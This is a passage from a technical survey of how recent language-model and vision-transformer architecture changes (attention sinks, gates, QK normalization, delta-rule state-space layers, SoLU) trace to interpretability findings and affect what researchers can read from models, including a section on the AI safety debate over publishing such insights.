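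The developers trained the same model with a variant of Muon that updates each attention head's query weights separately. They reasoned that heads differ, so a single adjustment for all of them fits none well. This finding is about how heads respond to training rather than what they compute. The developers found that the variant outperformed ordinary Muon, and they report that the developers of GLM 5 and Kimi K3 also saw a benefit.

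DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 also alter the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel streams and mixes them between layers using nonnegative matrices whose rows and columns each sum to one. These matrices cannot amplify their input, which solved the instability of an earlier version without this restriction. K3 replaces the plain sum of layer outputs with attention residuals, which let a layer select among the outputs of earlier layers. According to Rizwan and colleagues, the Kimi team made this change to counter dilution. In a pre-norm model, the stream grows with depth, so each layer contributes a shrinking share of what later layers receive. Raschka reports a small but consistent improvement, with about 4 percent more overhead in training and 2 percent more in use.

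Dilution is better understood than the outliers in DeepSeek-V4's experts, because it follows from adding up many outputs. But it still describes the size of a signal rather than what any component does.

Most of the new components in these models are meant to improve efficiency. Raschka regards attention residuals as the only component of K3 that is not an efficiency measure. The sink logit is a small part of DeepSeek-V4's design, which is mainly intended to reduce the computation and memory needed for long texts. On a text of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the cache that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needs.

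### From Mamba to Kimi K3

Three quarters of Kimi K3's layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which is related to the state-space models that researchers designed around induction. *SWGDN* (2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention as an extension of Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3.5 uses in three quarters of its layers. Gated DeltaNet in turn modifies Mamba-2, and its paper, cited in *HARTS* (2026), is titled *Gated Delta Networks: Improving Mamba2 with Delta Rule*.

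The state S of a Gated DeltaNet layer is a matrix that stores associations between keys and values. For each token, the layer first lets the old state fade and then corrects it:

S̄_t = α_t S_(t−1)

S_t = S̄_t + β_t (v_t − S̄_t k_t) k_tᵀ

Here k_t and v_t are the token's key and value, α_t sets how much of the old state remains, and β_t sets the strength of the correction. The product S̄_t k_t is the value the state currently returns for this key, so the layer writes only the difference between that value and the new one.

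Suppose the key has length 1, the state returns 3 for it after fading, and the new value is 5. After the update, the state returns 5 if β_t = 1 and 4 if β_t = 0.5. Plain linear attention would add the new value to the old one and return 8. The delta rule lets a model replace an association, which is useful if a name or variable changes its meaning within a text. In Kimi Delta Attention, α_t has a separate value for each coordinate of the key, so some parts of the state can fade faster than others.

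The short convolution has also survived. *What Broke & Why* describes one in Qwen3.5 that is four tokens wide, Mamba's default width, and explains that it supplies information about nearby positions. In Mamba, a short convolution associated each token with the one before it in recall tasks. Nobody has shown that short convolutions do the same in Qwen3.5 or K3.

It is hard to establish how much of this goes back to induction heads. Gu and Dao took a test task from that research, and Mamba-2 continued their work. But Rizwan and colleagues trace the delta rule to an older view of linear attention as a rapidly changing memory. The induction-head research did influence K3, but indirectly, through several designs whose designers had other reasons for their changes.

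The new layers have not replaced attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares seven hybrid models from 2026 and finds that in the median model, a quarter of the layers can still attend to the whole text. The share is 25.8 percent in K3 and 25.9 percent in its much smaller predecessor, Kimi Linear. Seven models are a small sample, and developers copy one another. Still, the pattern fits the earlier results on H3 and in *Zoology*, where adding a few attention layers made up for most of what fixed-size states lacked.

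### Citations and a survey of researchers

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) looked beyond individual teams' reports for influence across natural language processing. They built a network of 185,384 papers, made up of all papers from two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, the works those papers cite, and the works that cite them. They also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners between March and June 2024.

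Interpretability papers were well cited by ordinary measures. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1 percent chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, but the same was true of other subfields.

To learn how the cited work had influenced other research, the researchers classified 585 papers by hand from their titles and abstracts. Of these, 456 came from outside interpretability and drew heavily on at least one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of them proposed new methods, often for reasoning or reducing bias. Work on pretraining and architecture was less common.

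Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 22 drew heavily on some interpretability work. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that interpretability probably did not drive the most influential work in the field. The count depends on an automatic label from the search engine Semantic Scholar, and there is no matching count for another subfield to show whether 22 is high or low.

It also covers much more than findings about internals, because the researchers counted any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of "the behavior or inner workings" of language models. In two of their examples of influence, new prompting methods cite a study of which features of a prompt matter, and methods for reducing bias cite collections of stereotyped sentences. Neither the study nor the collections required looking inside a model. The number of influential papers that depend on findings about internals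 must therefore be smaller than 22, perhaps much smaller.

The survey results on architecture are similar. Of 138 respondents, 133 considered interpretability important, but mostly for understanding what models can and cannot do. Half named improving models' capabilities as a reason. Interpretability was rated very important for work on bias by 72 percent and for work on reasoning by 63 percent. For engineering large language models, 47 percent called it somewhat important and 31 percent called it unimportant, the highest "unimportant" share among the five areas they were asked about.

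Most respondents believed that progress in the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Those who worked in interpretability or often used its concepts rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. They may have judged it more accurately because they knew it better. Another explanation, suggested by Mosbach and colleagues, is that specialists think of the average paper while outsiders have read only the best-known ones.

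Some respondents who did not find interpretability useful believed that good models require only scale and performance, and that interpretability helps people understand models rather than build them. Others rejected the question because they valued understanding for its own sake.

These results have limited bearing on the cases of sinks, registers and state-space layers. The survey closed more than a year before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Its initial collection of papers left out the main machine learning conferences, including NeurIPS, where Qiu and colleagues presented their gate. It also left out the blog posts where much mechanistic interpretability work appears. The classifier that assigned papers outside the two conferences to subfields was right about interpretability papers 78.1 percent of the time on one test set and 87.8 percent on another.

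The survey respondents volunteered, so people interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond. Doctoral students made up 41.3 percent of them. Only five were full professors, and one was an industry practitioner who did not do research. Very few respondents can have been people who decide what goes into a large commercial model.

### The dispute over credit and publication

H3 started an argument among AI safety researchers in 2023, and Mamba revived it. Many of these researchers study model internals to make AI safer, but H3's designers credited that research with helping them build a faster competitor to the transformer. H3's computation for a text of n tokens grows roughly as n log n, compared with n² for a transformer. Going from a thousand tokens to a million therefore multiplies H3's computation by about 2,000 and the transformer's by about a million.

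Some researchers concluded that interpretability might do more harm than good. They argued that any insight into how models work can be used for either safety or capability, and that most will be used for capability, because making models more capable is easier than making them safe and many more people work on it. They recommended research aimed narrowly at safety, such as studying what a model values, and more caution about publishing general insights.

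Skeptics replied that interpretability deserved little credit for these architectures. Researchers had tested sequence models on small artificial tasks long before anyone described an induction head. Mamba's designers used neither the formal measure of induction heads nor the test with repeated random tokens that Olsson and colleagues had introduced. State-space models might have developed the same way without interpretability findings, and a statement that designers were "inspired by" a paper does not show how much the paper contributed.

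The evidence supports the skeptics more on Mamba than on H3. Associative recall and Mamba's selection mechanism both draw on older work, but Fu and colleagues credited mechanistic research with informing H3's design.

Part of the disagreement is about what "credit" means, so people can agree on the history and still disagree about how much interpretability contributed. Suppose that research on induction heads and the older tradition of artificial tasks would each have been enough to produce Mamba. Removing either one alone would then have changed nothing, so neither passes Orgad and colleagues' test of whether people would have acted otherwise. The Shapley value, a common way to divide credit, would give each source half, because it averages each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could have arrived.

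Another argument for calm was that such advances rarely keep their advantage as models are scaled up. Simpler designs with more data and computation have often overtaken neural networks with clever built-in structure. The exceptions raised in the discussion were basic components such as attention, residual connections, position encodings and normalization. On this view, an architecture inspired by interpretability was very unlikely to improve the most advanced models. Some who held this view became less confident after Mamba matched transformers twice its size.

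The later record counts against the strong form of the argument. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters uses sink logits, and one with 2.8 trillion uses output gates and descendants of Mamba-2. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* notes that K3 has 58 times as many parameters as Kimi Linear but nearly the same share of attention layers, so the developers kept this hybrid design when they scaled it up.

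A weaker form of the argument holds up better. H3's own layer, which follows the induction mechanism most closely, does not appear in any of these models. The parts that survived are general-purpose ones, such as gates, fading states and short convolutions, along with a few learned numbers in the softmax. They give a model more freedom, and how it uses that freedom depends on training. MiniMax rejected the sink logit, which also shows that developers test such changes and do not keep all of them.

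Adoption also does not show that interpretability made models much more capable. Kimi estimates that K3 turns computation into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, but attributes this to all the structural changes together with better training and data. In the controlled comparisons, the output gate alone improved perplexity by about 1 to 4 percent and made training more stable.

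People who favored open publication also argued that one more way to make models more capable adds little when many already exist, while a single workable idea can matter a great deal for a problem with few known solutions. They feared that restrictions would damage a young academic field and burden junior researchers, whose first papers were very unlikely to affect anything.

Neither side emphasized where the adopted changes came from. Bondarenko and colleagues wanted to compress models, Xiao and colleagues wanted to run them on endless text, Darcet and colleagues wanted to repair image features, and Qiu and colleagues wanted to find out what gates contribute. None of them was primarily trying to make AI safer, and they would have published their findings whatever safety researchers decided about their own. More caution among safety researchers could have held back Anthropic's work on induction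 heads and on outlier dimensions. Only the induction-head work has a traceable connection to the architecture of a very large released model, through Mamba.

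## How the redesigns changed what researchers can read from models

Most developers adopted sink logits, gates and QK normalization to make models more accurate, more stable or more efficient. These changes can also make models easier or harder to interpret, but that is a side effect. Registers are a partial exception, because Darcet and colleagues wanted cleaner attention maps as well as better features.

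### Two kinds of attention sink

A sink appears in an attention map as a bright column because many tokens attend to the same one. The column doesn't show whether those tokens receive anything from the sink. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore multiplies each attention weight by the vector it applies to and measures the length of the result.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, use the same idea to distinguish two kinds of sink that look identical on an attention map. A no-op sink has a value vector close to zero, so a head that attends to it writes almost nothing. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary size, so the head writes nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it.

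They prove that a strong sink can't produce a no-op in any other way. Suppose a head puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on the sink, its output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then the length of the sink's value vector is at most

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V = 8, the limit is about 0.53. The other value vectors receive too little attention to cancel a larger one.

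For broadcast sinks, they also measure the stable rank of the head's update, which is everything it writes to all the tokens. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1 if every token receives a multiple of the same vector, and 4 if the update is spread equally across four directions.

Fesser and colleagues tested these signs on small models that they trained to need one kind of sink or the other. In the no-op task, some tokens had to stay unchanged and the rest had to become zero. The trained head gave a spare token 99.3 percent of the attention from tokens that had to stay unchanged, and 1.2 percent from the others. After the output matrix, the spare token's value vector had length 0.063, compared with 7.9 for ordinary tokens. Setting this vector to zero left the error at 0.019. Replacing it with an ordinary value vector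 raised the error to 0.50, so attention to the spare token could change the output, but the token's own value vector was too small to have much effect.

In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to add a rotated copy of one selected token to every token in the sequence. Both layers developed a sink on the selected token. The researchers replaced the sink's value vector in the second layer with the one from another sequence, then measured the output's error against the correct answer for that other sequence's selected token. The replacement reduced the error from 1.91 to 0.23. The same replacement in the first layer reduced it only to 1.87, even though zeroing that layer's sink had severely damaged performance on the task. An ablation can therefore show that a model needs a component without showing that the component carries the information in question.

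### Both kinds in trained vision models

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in the largest DINOv2 model. Its early and middle layers had sinks whose value vectors were less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens, as in a no-op. Deeper layers had sinks with value vectors of ordinary length and updates of stable rank close to 1. In this model, a smaller DINOv2 model and an OpenCLIP model, the sinks moved from the class token in early layers to image patches in later ones.

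They then intervened on the sinks and measured how much the final patch vectors changed. As in the small model, zeroing the no-op sinks' value vectors had little effect, while inserting an ordinary value vector or blocking attention to the sink had a much larger effect.

For broadcast sinks, zeroing the value vector or blocking attention substantially changed the final patch vectors. Replacing the value vector with the head's average sink value, or with one from a different image, had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value vector. This suggests that the sink in the tested heads mostly sends the same vector regardless of the image, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that DINOv2 keeps its accuracy when every register holds its average value. A broadcast sink in a trained model may therefore act more like a built-in constant than a way to distribute information about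 the image.

### Registers move sinks, and gates change the mix

In the DINOv2 model with four registers, the registers take over most of the attention that would otherwise go to patches and the class token. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink among the registers, mostly no-op sinks but also some broadcast sinks, so the model still does the same computation, but in the registers.

Moving the sinks to registers still helps researchers, because the sinks are now at known positions instead of on whichever background patches they happened to land on. However, Lappe and Giese found that in the last layer of the largest models, the class token draws mainly on the registers, which a map of the patches alone leaves out.

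To study gating, Fesser and colleagues trained four large vision transformers on ImageNet for 50 epochs without registers. One was a standard model, one had an output gate, and the other two had what the researchers call a global pathway. This pathway pools all tokens into one vector in each layer and returns it to every token through a small gate of its own. Because the pooled vector has no position in the sequence, no token has to act as a broadcast sink. The table gives the number of sinks per image and two quality measures, in percent.

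| Model | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks | All sinks | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation, VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 60.2 | 60.1 |
| Output gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 61.0 | 59.5 |
| Global pathway | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 54.9 | 52.7 |
| Gate and global pathway | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 60.6 | 61.0 |

The gate eliminated no-op sinks, as expected, but broadcast sinks became about 40 times as common. Fesser and colleagues conclude that once a model can suppress a head's output directly, it organizes its shared computation differently. Even so, sinks were rare, at 3.88 per image across 368 heads, or about 1 percent.

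The increase in broadcast sinks is more reliable than the disappearance of no-op sinks. In the table, a head counts as having a sink if at least 90 percent of tokens give at least half their attention to the same token. When the rule requires this of every token, the standard model had only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so there was almost nothing to remove, but broadcast sinks still rose from 0.02 to 1.56. Each model comes from a single training run, and the two with the global pathway also started with a different scaling of the layers' outputs.

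The label "broadcast" may also be wrong for some of the 3.80 sinks, because the count classifies a sink by the length of its value vector, which the head computes before the gate acts. In a gated model, a head can attend to a token with an ordinary value vector and then close its gate, so it writes almost nothing. Measuring each head's update after the gate would show whether this happens. Mislabeling can't explain the whole change, though, because the total number of sinks rose from 0.45 to 3.88.

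In the language models, by contrast, gates removed more than 80 percent of first-token sinks. Those studies looked only at the first token, while Fesser and colleagues counted sinks at any position. The standard vision model also had few sinks to begin with. Gating made attention maps cleaner in large language models but added bright columns to the maps in this vision model.

The global pathway shows that a model doesn't necessarily use a new component for its intended purpose. In the two-layer broadcast task, attention still put an average weight of 0.91 on one token after the researchers added the pathway. That weight fell to 0.06 only when they also penalized attention for writing the same vector to every token. Both vision models with the pathway had this penalty, whereas DINOv2 used its registers without one.

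### Grouped-query attention and compact circuits

The most striking claim about localization concerns grouped-query attention, a redesign with no connection to interpretability. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, while each keeps its own queries. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads in each layer but only two sets of keys and values, so its cache is a sixth of the size it would be with standard attention. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports, quotes the Qwen2 developers as adopting grouped-query attention in place of the standard kind. Grouped-query attention is meant to make inference more efficient, so it can serve as a comparison case for the redesigns that followed findings about internals.

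Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Qwen2.5 models with three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values. The models had to complete facts, continue repeated sequences of random tokens (the induction task), and identify an indirect object. In the indirect-object task, a sentence mentions Mary and John and says that John gives something away, and the model must name Mary as the recipient. Venkatesh ablated heads one by one, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cause 80 percent damage.

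| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts known to the whole family | Facts known to this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Damaging recall of facts known to the whole model family took 50 ablations in Pythia-1.4B and one in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts circuit concentration better than parameter count does, and that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to study than people assume. However, the number of ablations depends heavily on which facts are tested. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 on the shared facts but only 4 on the larger set that it knew itself. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper reports one ablation in its table but eight in its text.

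The two families also differ in how much one ablation removes. Removing one set of values in Qwen2.5-1.5B disables six query heads. For factual recall, the models still differ after accounting for this, because six query heads are about 2 percent of Qwen2.5-1.5B's total, while 50 heads are 13 percent of Pythia-1.4B's. For induction, the difference might disappear. If each of the six ablations disabled a separate group, they removed 36 query heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B.

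More seriously, the single ablation may not have hit a circuit for facts at all. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the decisive component was in the first layer for both factual recall and the indirect-object task. In the smaller model, removing one set of values there reduced factual accuracy by 97.2 percent, as much as removing the layer's entire attention. Every later layer depends on the first, so this damage might have ruined any other task too. Venkatesh's control ablations targeted other layers, where they did no harm, but did not test whether the first-layer ablation left unrelated abilities intact. If it did not, the result identifies a component the whole model needs and is little evidence of where the model stores facts or how it retrieves them.

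The models also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh used plain completions for Pythia and a question-and-answer format for Qwen2.5, and the shared sets contained 84 facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models trained with and without grouped queries.

### What analysts read from the weights

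Some methods for analyzing attention use the weights alone. In plain attention without position terms, the score between tokens i and j is

s_ij = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d

where x_i and x_j are the normalized vectors entering the layer. Because the value and output matrices act as one when there is no gate, the head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the vectors x_j W_V W_O.

The product W_Q W_Kᵀ determines which pairs of tokens match, and W_V W_O determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. Both products are fixed once training ends, so a researcher can study them without running the model.

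The score is also bilinear, which means that if either vector is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the parts' scores. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) splits each token's vector into features and uses this property to calculate how much every pair of features adds to the score. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) folds the constant terms in models such as GPT-2 into the token vectors, which preserves the bilinear form.

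Rotary position encoding, now common in language models, complicates the interpretation of a head's query-key weights. It rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position, which places a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ and gives a different matrix for every distance between tokens. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) reports that this reverses the meaning of a weight statistic that measures how much a head's query-key matrix acts as a rotation. The strongest previous-token heads had median rankings between the 79th and 89th percentiles on this statistic in three models with rotary positions, but between the 14th and 26th in four models with other position schemes. An analyst who learned to recognize previous-token heads from GPT-2's weights would therefore look for the wrong heads in Llama 3.

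### The effect of QK normalization and output gates

*The novelty exposed* lists Qwen3 and OLMo 2 among the models with QK normalization and quotes the Qwen3 developers' reason for it, stable training. In Qwen3, as *Sable* (2026) describes it, each head normalizes its queries and keys with learned gains before the rotary step. Leaving the rotation aside, the score becomes

s_ij = √d · x_i W_Q G W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / (‖x_i W_Q‖ ‖x_j W_K‖)

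where G is a diagonal matrix holding the products of the query and key gains. The matrix in the numerator is still fixed, but the score also depends on two lengths that vary from token to token. Some versions also subtract each vector's mean and add a learned constant. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024), this does not change what QK normalization can express.

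The query's length multiplies all of token i's scores by the same factor, so it makes the attention sharper or flatter without changing which token ranks first. The key's length, however, can change the ranking. If a key has a part of length 3 that points in the same direction as the query and a part of length 4 at right angles to the query, its dot product with a query of length 1 is 3, with or without the second part. After both vectors are scaled to length 1, the dot product is 3/5 with the second part and 1 without it. A feature that the query ignores can therefore lower the score, and the entries in a table of feature pairs no longer sum to the score.

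Normalization also discards any information in the vectors' lengths. *QUEST* (2026) describes an artificial task in which the length of an input vector gives an initial clue to the answer. Models with QK normalization had a success rate close to zero on this task, which the paper attributes to the lost lengths. A researcher who reads W_Q W_Kᵀ without accounting for the denominator might conclude that such a model uses information that its attention scores cannot contain.

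An output gate changes the other product. If g_i holds the gate values for the receiving token i, the head's output is

Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V diag(g_i) W_O

The gate acts between W_V and W_O, so the two no longer combine into one fixed matrix. If a token's value vector is (3, 4), a gate of (0.9, 0.1) passes (2.7, 0.4) to the output matrix, and a gate of (0.1, 0.9) passes (0.3, 3.6). The same head can therefore produce different outputs while attending equally strongly to the same token. A gate with only one value per head factors out of the product, so it changes the size of the output but not its direction.

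The redesigns differ in how much they disturb these two products:

| Redesign | W_Q W_Kᵀ | W_V W_O |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Clip | Fixed after training | Fixed |
| Sink logit | Fixed | Fixed, with the output scaled by one number per token |
| QK normalization | Fixed apart from the gains, but token-dependent lengths divide the scores | Fixed |
| Output gate, one value per head | Fixed | Fixed, with the output scaled by one number per token |
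| Output gate, one value per coordinate | Fixed | Different for each receiving token |

These difficulties follow from the equations, but researchers can work around them for a particular text by recording the lengths and gate values and holding them constant, which makes both formulas linear again. Analysts already do something similar with the scaling factor of ordinary normalization. With this method, researchers can no longer describe a head for all texts at once, and they have to explain separately why the gate took the values it did.

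### A test on a normalized model

In *Autonomy-of-Heads*, Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) incidentally tested whether weight-based analysis still works with QK normalization. They wanted to speed up models on long texts by finding, from the weights alone, which attention heads need access to the whole text. For each head, they calculated the effective rank of its query-key matrix, which estimates how many directions matter in matching queries to keys. A low value suggests that the head responds to something specific and may need to attend to tokens far back in the text.

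They used full attention in the half of the heads with the lowest effective rank and restricted the other heads to the first 128 and the latest 256 tokens. The table shows the average score on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks.

| Heads with full attention | Qwen3-8B (QK normalization) | Llama-3.1-8B (no QK normalization) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.10 | 48.65 |
| Half with the lowest effective rank | 38.78 | 47.55 |
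| Random half | 29.53 | 30.89 |
| Half with the highest effective rank | 21.45 | 23.31 |

The ranking worked at least as well in the normalized model, even though the formula leaves out the learned gains. This is plausible because dividing scores by the lengths of queries and keys doesn't change the weight matrices or their singular values. But sorting heads into two groups is a modest task that doesn't test whether the matrix correctly predicts which token a head will attend to. The token-dependent lengths should matter for that prediction.

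*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for concern about gated models. It argues that linear probes succeed on transformers because W_V W_O and the final output matrix are linear. A feature that later layers read through a linear map must lie in consistent directions, which a probe can find.

Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular division and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, but a linear probe on the vectors fed into that network reached only about 20 percent. In some other runs, the model arranged its numbers in a regular circular pattern, and the probe worked. A nonlinear readout therefore allows, but doesn't guarantee, representations that linear probes can't read.

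An output gate is a much milder change than a nonlinear output network. It scales the coordinates of a value vector without mixing them, and gated language models still have a linear output layer, so probes will probably continue to work on them. Saurez and colleagues' evidence doesn't cover gated models, because none of their four language models has an output gate.

### Transformer tools on Mamba

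A state-space model has no attention map, but its equations imply something similar. Substituting Mamba's state update into itself gives the weight with which the input at position j reaches the output at position i:

C_i A_i A_(i−1) … A_(j+1) B_j

A single token that preserves only 1 percent of the state nearly erases everything before it. These weights can be negative and don't sum to one, so researchers must read a map of them differently from an attention map.

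Researchers have adapted several methods for studying transformers to Mamba, and Jiang and Zhang survey this work in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026). Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted circuit discovery for the indirect-object task. Sharma and colleagues adapted ROME, a method for locating and editing a fact in a model's weights, and traced facts to the network's middle layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues adapted relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back to the input. Ali and colleagues rewrote Mamba's computation as an attention matrix that depends on the input.

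Methods that only read or replace a layer's input and output vectors need the least change to work on Mamba, because Mamba has a residual stream, as transformers do. Arora, Rathi and colleagues could use the same restoration procedure on both architectures, but they had to look inside Mamba's layers to find the role of the short convolution.

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, also work on Mamba's activations. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) found that circuits built from these features had the strongest causal effect among the methods it tested. Mamba's circuits scored 0.78 for similarity to transformer circuits in activations but only 0.23 in function. Similar activations are therefore weak evidence that a Mamba circuit does the same job as its transformer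 counterpart. The recurrent state, which holds Mamba's memory of earlier tokens, needs a separate tool, and *WriteSAE* (2026) proposes sparse autoencoders for it.

Jiang and Zhang tested the common shortcut of finding the units that respond most strongly to something and treating them as the circuit. They studied the "state sink", their name for Mamba's tendency to use an unusually large step size Δ at boundary tokens, such as the start token and line breaks. In Mamba-1, where each channel has its own step size, the shortcut worked. Removing the channels specialized for the start token from a 2.8-billion-parameter model raised the loss just after that token by 2.13 nats more than removing random channels did.

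In Mamba-2, all the channels in a head share one step size, and the shortcut gave ambiguous results. Jiang and Zhang selected two sets of heads in a 2.7-billion-parameter model, one by specialization for the start token and the other by overall strength of response. The sets had only 13 heads in common. Removing the first set hurt the model's prediction of line breaks by 6.79 nats more than removing random heads did, and removing the second hurt it by 7.34 nats more. When they left the 13 common heads in place, the effects were 6.58 and 1.68 nats, so each criterion found some heads that matter and missed others.

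The signal that identified the specialized heads also wasn't what made them important. Disturbing the input-dependent part of Δ changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Without these heads, the model failed all 30 trials of finding an item in a 1,024-token text, a task it had otherwise completed every time. The heads therefore differ from no-op sinks in attention, which contribute almost nothing.

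Jiang and Zhang suspect that the shared step size is responsible, because a head that serves many channels can't specialize in one kind of token. Grouping Mamba-1's channels at random did not reproduce the pattern, so larger units alone don't explain it. However, the two models also differ in training data, head size and state size. If Jiang and Zhang are right, probes should locate computations more precisely in Kimi Delta Attention, where each coordinate of the key has its own rate of forgetting, than in Gated DeltaNet, where the coordinates share one rate.

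### Tally by sense

| Sense of "interpretable" | Easier | Harder or unresolved | Controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable attention maps | Registers clear the spikes from DINOv2's patches, and gates remove most first-token sinks in larger language models | A gated vision transformer had more sinks than the standard one | Yes, but with single runs for the gated vision transformer |
| Fewer components per computation | Qwen2.5 needs fewer ablations than Pythia | One ablation silences several heads and may damage unrelated abilities | No |
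| Valid analysis tools | Sink logits and QK-Clip leave the fixed matrices intact, and a weight-based ranking of heads works on Qwen3-8B | QK normalization and per-coordinate gates add token-dependent terms, and probes give ambiguous results in Mamba-2 | No, only equations and tests on released models |
| Less hidden computation | Registers put sinks at known positions | Both kinds of sink persist in the registers, and gate values are a further place to check | Partly, since the DINOv2 models with and without registers come from separate training runs |

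The controlled comparisons show how many sinks a model has and where they are. They don't measure whether researchers can explain the redesigned model's behavior any better. Testing that would require analyzing matched models with the same tools and checking the explanations against interventions.

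## Architectures designed to be easier to interpret

Unlike most developers in the earlier cases, a few researchers have changed an architecture to make the model easier to understand, and then measured whether it was. They tried a new activation function, models without normalization layers, and models in which nearly all weights are zero. All three changes were responses to obstacles researchers met when studying the internals of transformers.

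### Superposition

Many neurons in a feed-forward block respond to several different things, which makes the block harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one recognizable thing. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws.

The superposition hypothesis explains such neurons by supposing that a network represents more features than it has neurons. It can do this by giving features directions that are not quite at right angles to each other. For instance, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, a reading along its direction gives 1 and a reading along either other direction gives −0.5. A nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero removes the false readings. If a second feature is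 active at the same time, also with strength 1, the reading for each of the two is only 0.5. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile when features are rarely active together.

If the hypothesis is right, a design that prevents superposition should make neurons clearer and the model worse.

### Softmax Linear Units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues replaced the usual nonlinear function in the feed-forward block with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

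SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

SoLU leaves a feature that uses one neuron almost unchanged but shrinks a feature spread over many neurons. With four neurons, for example, it turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Training should therefore favor features that line up with single neurons.

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but models using it performed only as well as standard models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a normalization layer after the SoLU eliminated this performance loss. At every size up to 50 billion parameters, the new model performed as well as a standard model 0.95 to 1.05 times as large.

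Some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron reading text excerpts that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 percent in the standard design to about 60 percent in the SoLU design, but in the 64-layer model it rose only from 33 to 42 percent. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but no SoLU scored about halfway between the two designs, so part of the gain probably came from the normalization.

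In practice, SoLU also helped the team understand many neurons in models' first feed-forward layers, where it had made almost no progress with ordinary models. These included separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

But the extra normalization layer partly undoes the effect of SoLU, because it rescales vectors to the same length. For example, SoLU turns (1, 0, 1, 0) into about (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0), which is about a seventh as long as its output for (4, 0, 0, 0). Normalization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives both vectors a length of 2. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore be shrunk by SoLU and then regain its full size.

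Elhage, Hume and colleagues found signs that this happens. One of them sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among examples that activated the neuron weakly, unrelated text was much more common after the normalization than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the person sorting knew which examples were which. Still, the result fits with performance recovering when the model could use superposition again. The researchers warn that someone looking only at the values before normalization could miss these features and believe they had understood everything.

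The researchers also later lost confidence in their measure and now consider it a poor guide for choosing architectures. In a note added to the paper, they explain that a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about what it does when it is weakly active, especially in a design that rewards clean strong activations. Although the rise from 35 to 60 percent is good evidence that strong activations became easier to label, it is weak evidence that the models became easier to understand.

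### Removing layer normalization

Normalization also interferes with direct logit attribution, a basic calculation of how much one component raised the score of each possible next token. The final residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can multiply the component's contribution by the output matrix to get these amounts. But before applying the output matrix, the model divides the stream by its standard deviation, which depends on every component.

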